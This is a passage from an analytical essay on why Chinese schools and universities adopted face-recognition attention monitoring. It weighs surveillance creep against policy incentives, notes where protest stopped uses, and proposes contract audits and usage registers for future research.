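Many systems were monitoring products from the start. Hikvision and Hanwang sold behaviour scores, Taigusys sold warnings about "problem students", and from the start of its pilot, China Pharmaceutical University used cameras to record lowered heads as well as attendance. Surveillance creep can still occur later, for example if a school passes the scores to universities, but it does not explain why these systems were installed.

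In universities, the demand for a head-up rate also came before the software. Inspectors were already counting raised heads by hand, and the cameras automated the count. This is the opposite of reverse adaptation, in which the equipment comes first and the aim follows.

Automation still changed the practice considerably. China Newsweek described the old inspections as random and fairly lenient, whereas software can record how often students look up and how long they look down. If Nanjing's 113 new classrooms each held eight lessons a day, they would hold 4,520 in a five-day week. Ten inspectors who each visited ten of those lessons would see about 2 percent of them, while cameras could cover them all. Lecturers may have put up with the inspections partly because they were rare, as Marx's remark about inefficiency would suggest. Koops thinks people should debate questions like whether roughly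 fifty times as much counting amounts to a different kind of activity.

National policy is another possible explanation. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at Go. According to Sixth Tone, the central government published an ambitious AI development plan less than two months later, and Chinese investors supplied 48 percent of the world's venture funding for AI that year. Hanwang launched its classroom system in December 2017, and the Hangzhou, Niulanshan and Xiaoshun trials all began in 2018.

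The plan gave schools a reason to look modern. Hangzhou No. 11 presented its cameras as part of a "five-star smart campus initiative". When students elsewhere asked why their schools were collecting facial data, someone online replied that the principal probably wanted to add to his career achievements. Advances in deep learning also made face recognition much more reliable in the same years, so the timing does not prove that policy was the cause.

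If schools adopt monitoring because officials reward them for buying equipment, many will buy systems and then neglect them. If surveillance creep explains the spread, schools will find more and more uses for the systems they own. Li Mingliang of Tianjin Foreign Studies University says quite a few universities built systems in a hurry and hardly used them, which fits the policy explanation better. The universities Gao Ming describes, which use the figures to choose lecturers, are better evidence of creep, unless they were simply applying rules written for inspectors to the software's counts.

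### Where the spread stopped

The Shaanxi university is the best counterexample to the idea that surveillance spreads steadily. It installed cameras in all its multimedia classrooms several years ago, so managers have had time to attach consequences to the data. China Newsweek reports that the university still judges lecturers mainly on student ratings and on whether they complete their courses.

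Other systems stalled because nobody had the time or wish to act on the results. Niulanshan's teachers looked at the weekly reports only occasionally. Liu Han, the philosophy lecturer, said that teachers at his university had asked several times for staff to deal with attendance, without success. Marx expected technology to make surveillance depend less on labour. Measurement now takes less labour, but a person still has to speak to the student who is playing a game, and lecturers who fear bad student ratings have a reason not to.

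Protest stopped some uses quickly. Officials in Jinhua suspended the headbands within days of The Wall Street Journal's article, and a few hours after ThePaper published a critical commentary, Nanjing University announced that it had stopped counting raised heads. Marx asks whether a slope is really slippery or has "bumps and even barricades". These protests were bumps, because each stopped only one use at one institution.

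Marx also asks how easily an organisation can give up a system after spending heavily on it. Nanjing needs its cameras for streaming, so keeping them doesn't necessarily mean that monitoring will return. But the university could resume the count by changing a setting, without a new purchase that outsiders might notice.

### What more capable AI changes

Inaccurate software did little to stop schools from installing cameras. Wang Shengjin, an engineering professor at Tsinghua University, admitted to Sixth Tone that face recognition was imperfect, but said "you can't always wait for technology to become perfect before using it". He thought wider use would reveal the problems and lead to solutions. Niulanshan's principal thought his school's system was of little use, but kept it because it was free.

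It was more of a barrier to using the results. At Niulanshan, for instance, a teacher wanted to know what the numbers in the reports meant. Current general-purpose models can explain such numbers in plain language, though the explanation may be wrong. They could also draft a message to the student or a warning to the lecturer, which would reduce the work that has kept many reports unread. Greater capability will probably matter most in making the results easier to use.

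Lecturers and commentators complained that head counters treat note-taking as inattention. A better model that recognises note-taking would resolve that complaint, but not the objections about power and privacy.

Price matters less when a company gives its system away or a tender includes it, but it could matter to schools that have cameras and no analysis. Suppose a university uses one of Nanjing's 7,000-yuan computers for five years, with 200 teaching days a year and eight lessons a day, and analyses one picture a minute in 40-minute lessons:

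5 × 200 × 8 × 40 = 320,000 pictures

7,000 / 320,000 ≈ 0.02 yuan per picture

A general-purpose model would be cheaper for analysing the room if it cost less than about a third of a US cent. The comparison slightly favours the model, because the computer also does other work.

Journalists learned what Nanjing's system could do by reading the tender for the monitoring equipment. If a member of staff uploaded pictures from an existing camera to a general-purpose model that the school already paid for, there might be no tender to read.

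Stored recordings carry a similar risk. Marx borrowed the phrase "socially freeze-dried" for information that an organisation can keep and analyse years later for a different purpose. Universities record lectures so that students can rewatch them, and a capable model could search those recordings for inattentive students. That would meet all five conditions for creep if the university introduced it gradually. It would also resemble the Danish case, in which a new technique made it possible to use a cigarette butt as evidence. But the Bornholm police also needed carelessness by the burglars and a gap in the law, and a university would need staff who wanted the results and rules that allowed the search.

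### Shops and workplaces

Companies sell similar software to shops. KFC and the search company Baidu have worked on face recognition that tailors a customer's order to their age, gender and mood. Ovopark, whose software labelled Sixth Tone's reporter angry, helps shops identify regular customers and see their past purchases.

Ovopark also sells shopping malls a screen that scores a visitor's attractiveness and offers a bigger discount for a higher score. The company adjusted the scoring so that nobody would get a very low mark. A mall has good reason to flatter customers because they can walk away, but a school has much less to lose from an insulting score because its pupils have to stay.

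Workplaces are more like schools, because employers can punish people who refuse monitoring. Workplaces also provide clearer examples of systems being put to new uses. Kornweitz describes systems for controlling access to company premises, which employers could reuse to track attendance or, during the pandemic, to check for face masks.

In his 1986 essay, Marx described a New Jersey hospital whose system tracked where people were, alerted a guard if someone stayed too long in one place, and supplied information to "evaluate tardy employees". The hospital's director had presented the system as a tool for efficiency as well as security, so this is not a clear case of surveillance creep. As at Nanjing, whether it was creep depends on what the staff had thought the system was for.

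Monitoring may move from shops or offices into schools, but these examples are equally consistent with companies offering the same technology to every potential customer and each institution using it in a way that suits its power over people.

### What a few scandals can show

A few cases are enough to show that each step can happen and that protest can reverse some of them, but not how often the steps happen, because scandals are not a random sample. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 schools penalise pupils for low scores and the other 800 leave the reports unread. If 5 percent of the first group and 0.5 percent of the second cause a scandal, the public will hear of 10 punitive schools and 4 others. Punitive schools would make up 71 percent of the known cases but only 20 percent of all schools.

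The sample may also be biased in the other direction. If successful creep is hard to notice, as Koops's definition suggests, the schools where it went furthest may never have appeared in the news.

Researchers could do much better by choosing universities at random and collecting three kinds of records. Contracts show what each institution bought and when. Audits show which functions are running. A register of use would record who switched on each function, who saw the results and what they did with them. The explanations predict different patterns:

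| Explanation | What contracts would show | What audits and registers would show |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance creep | Monitoring is absent or a minor item at first | Staff switch on more functions over time and later attach consequences |
| Sold for monitoring | Scores are a main feature of the first purchase | Staff use the scores from the first term |
| Automated inspection | Most buyers already counted heads by hand | Software counts replace inspectors' counts under existing rules |
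| Reward for adoption | Purchases cluster after national plans or before evaluations | Many systems are idle |

A sample of 100 universities would give a useful first estimate of the share that tie classroom scores to marks or appraisals. If 20 of them did, the true share would probably be between about 12 and 28 percent. Researchers would have to inspect the software as well as ask managers about it, because managers at the same school have given conflicting accounts of what it did.

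Universities could start keeping registers now. According to Kornweitz, Koops recommends that organisations regularly assess how a system is working, discuss possible creep, and justify any change of use or make it more acceptable. Written records of these steps would provide the evidence that is now missing.

Researchers could also follow individual students' data. *Criminal Data Function Creep* combined interviews with an analysis of 104 New Jersey residents' criminal records, from public and private sources, to study what happens when companies reuse court information in background checks. In a similar study of classroom scores, researchers could ask 100 students for permission to trace every record of their attention, then find out which staff, parents or companies received those records and whether anyone used them in decisions about the students.
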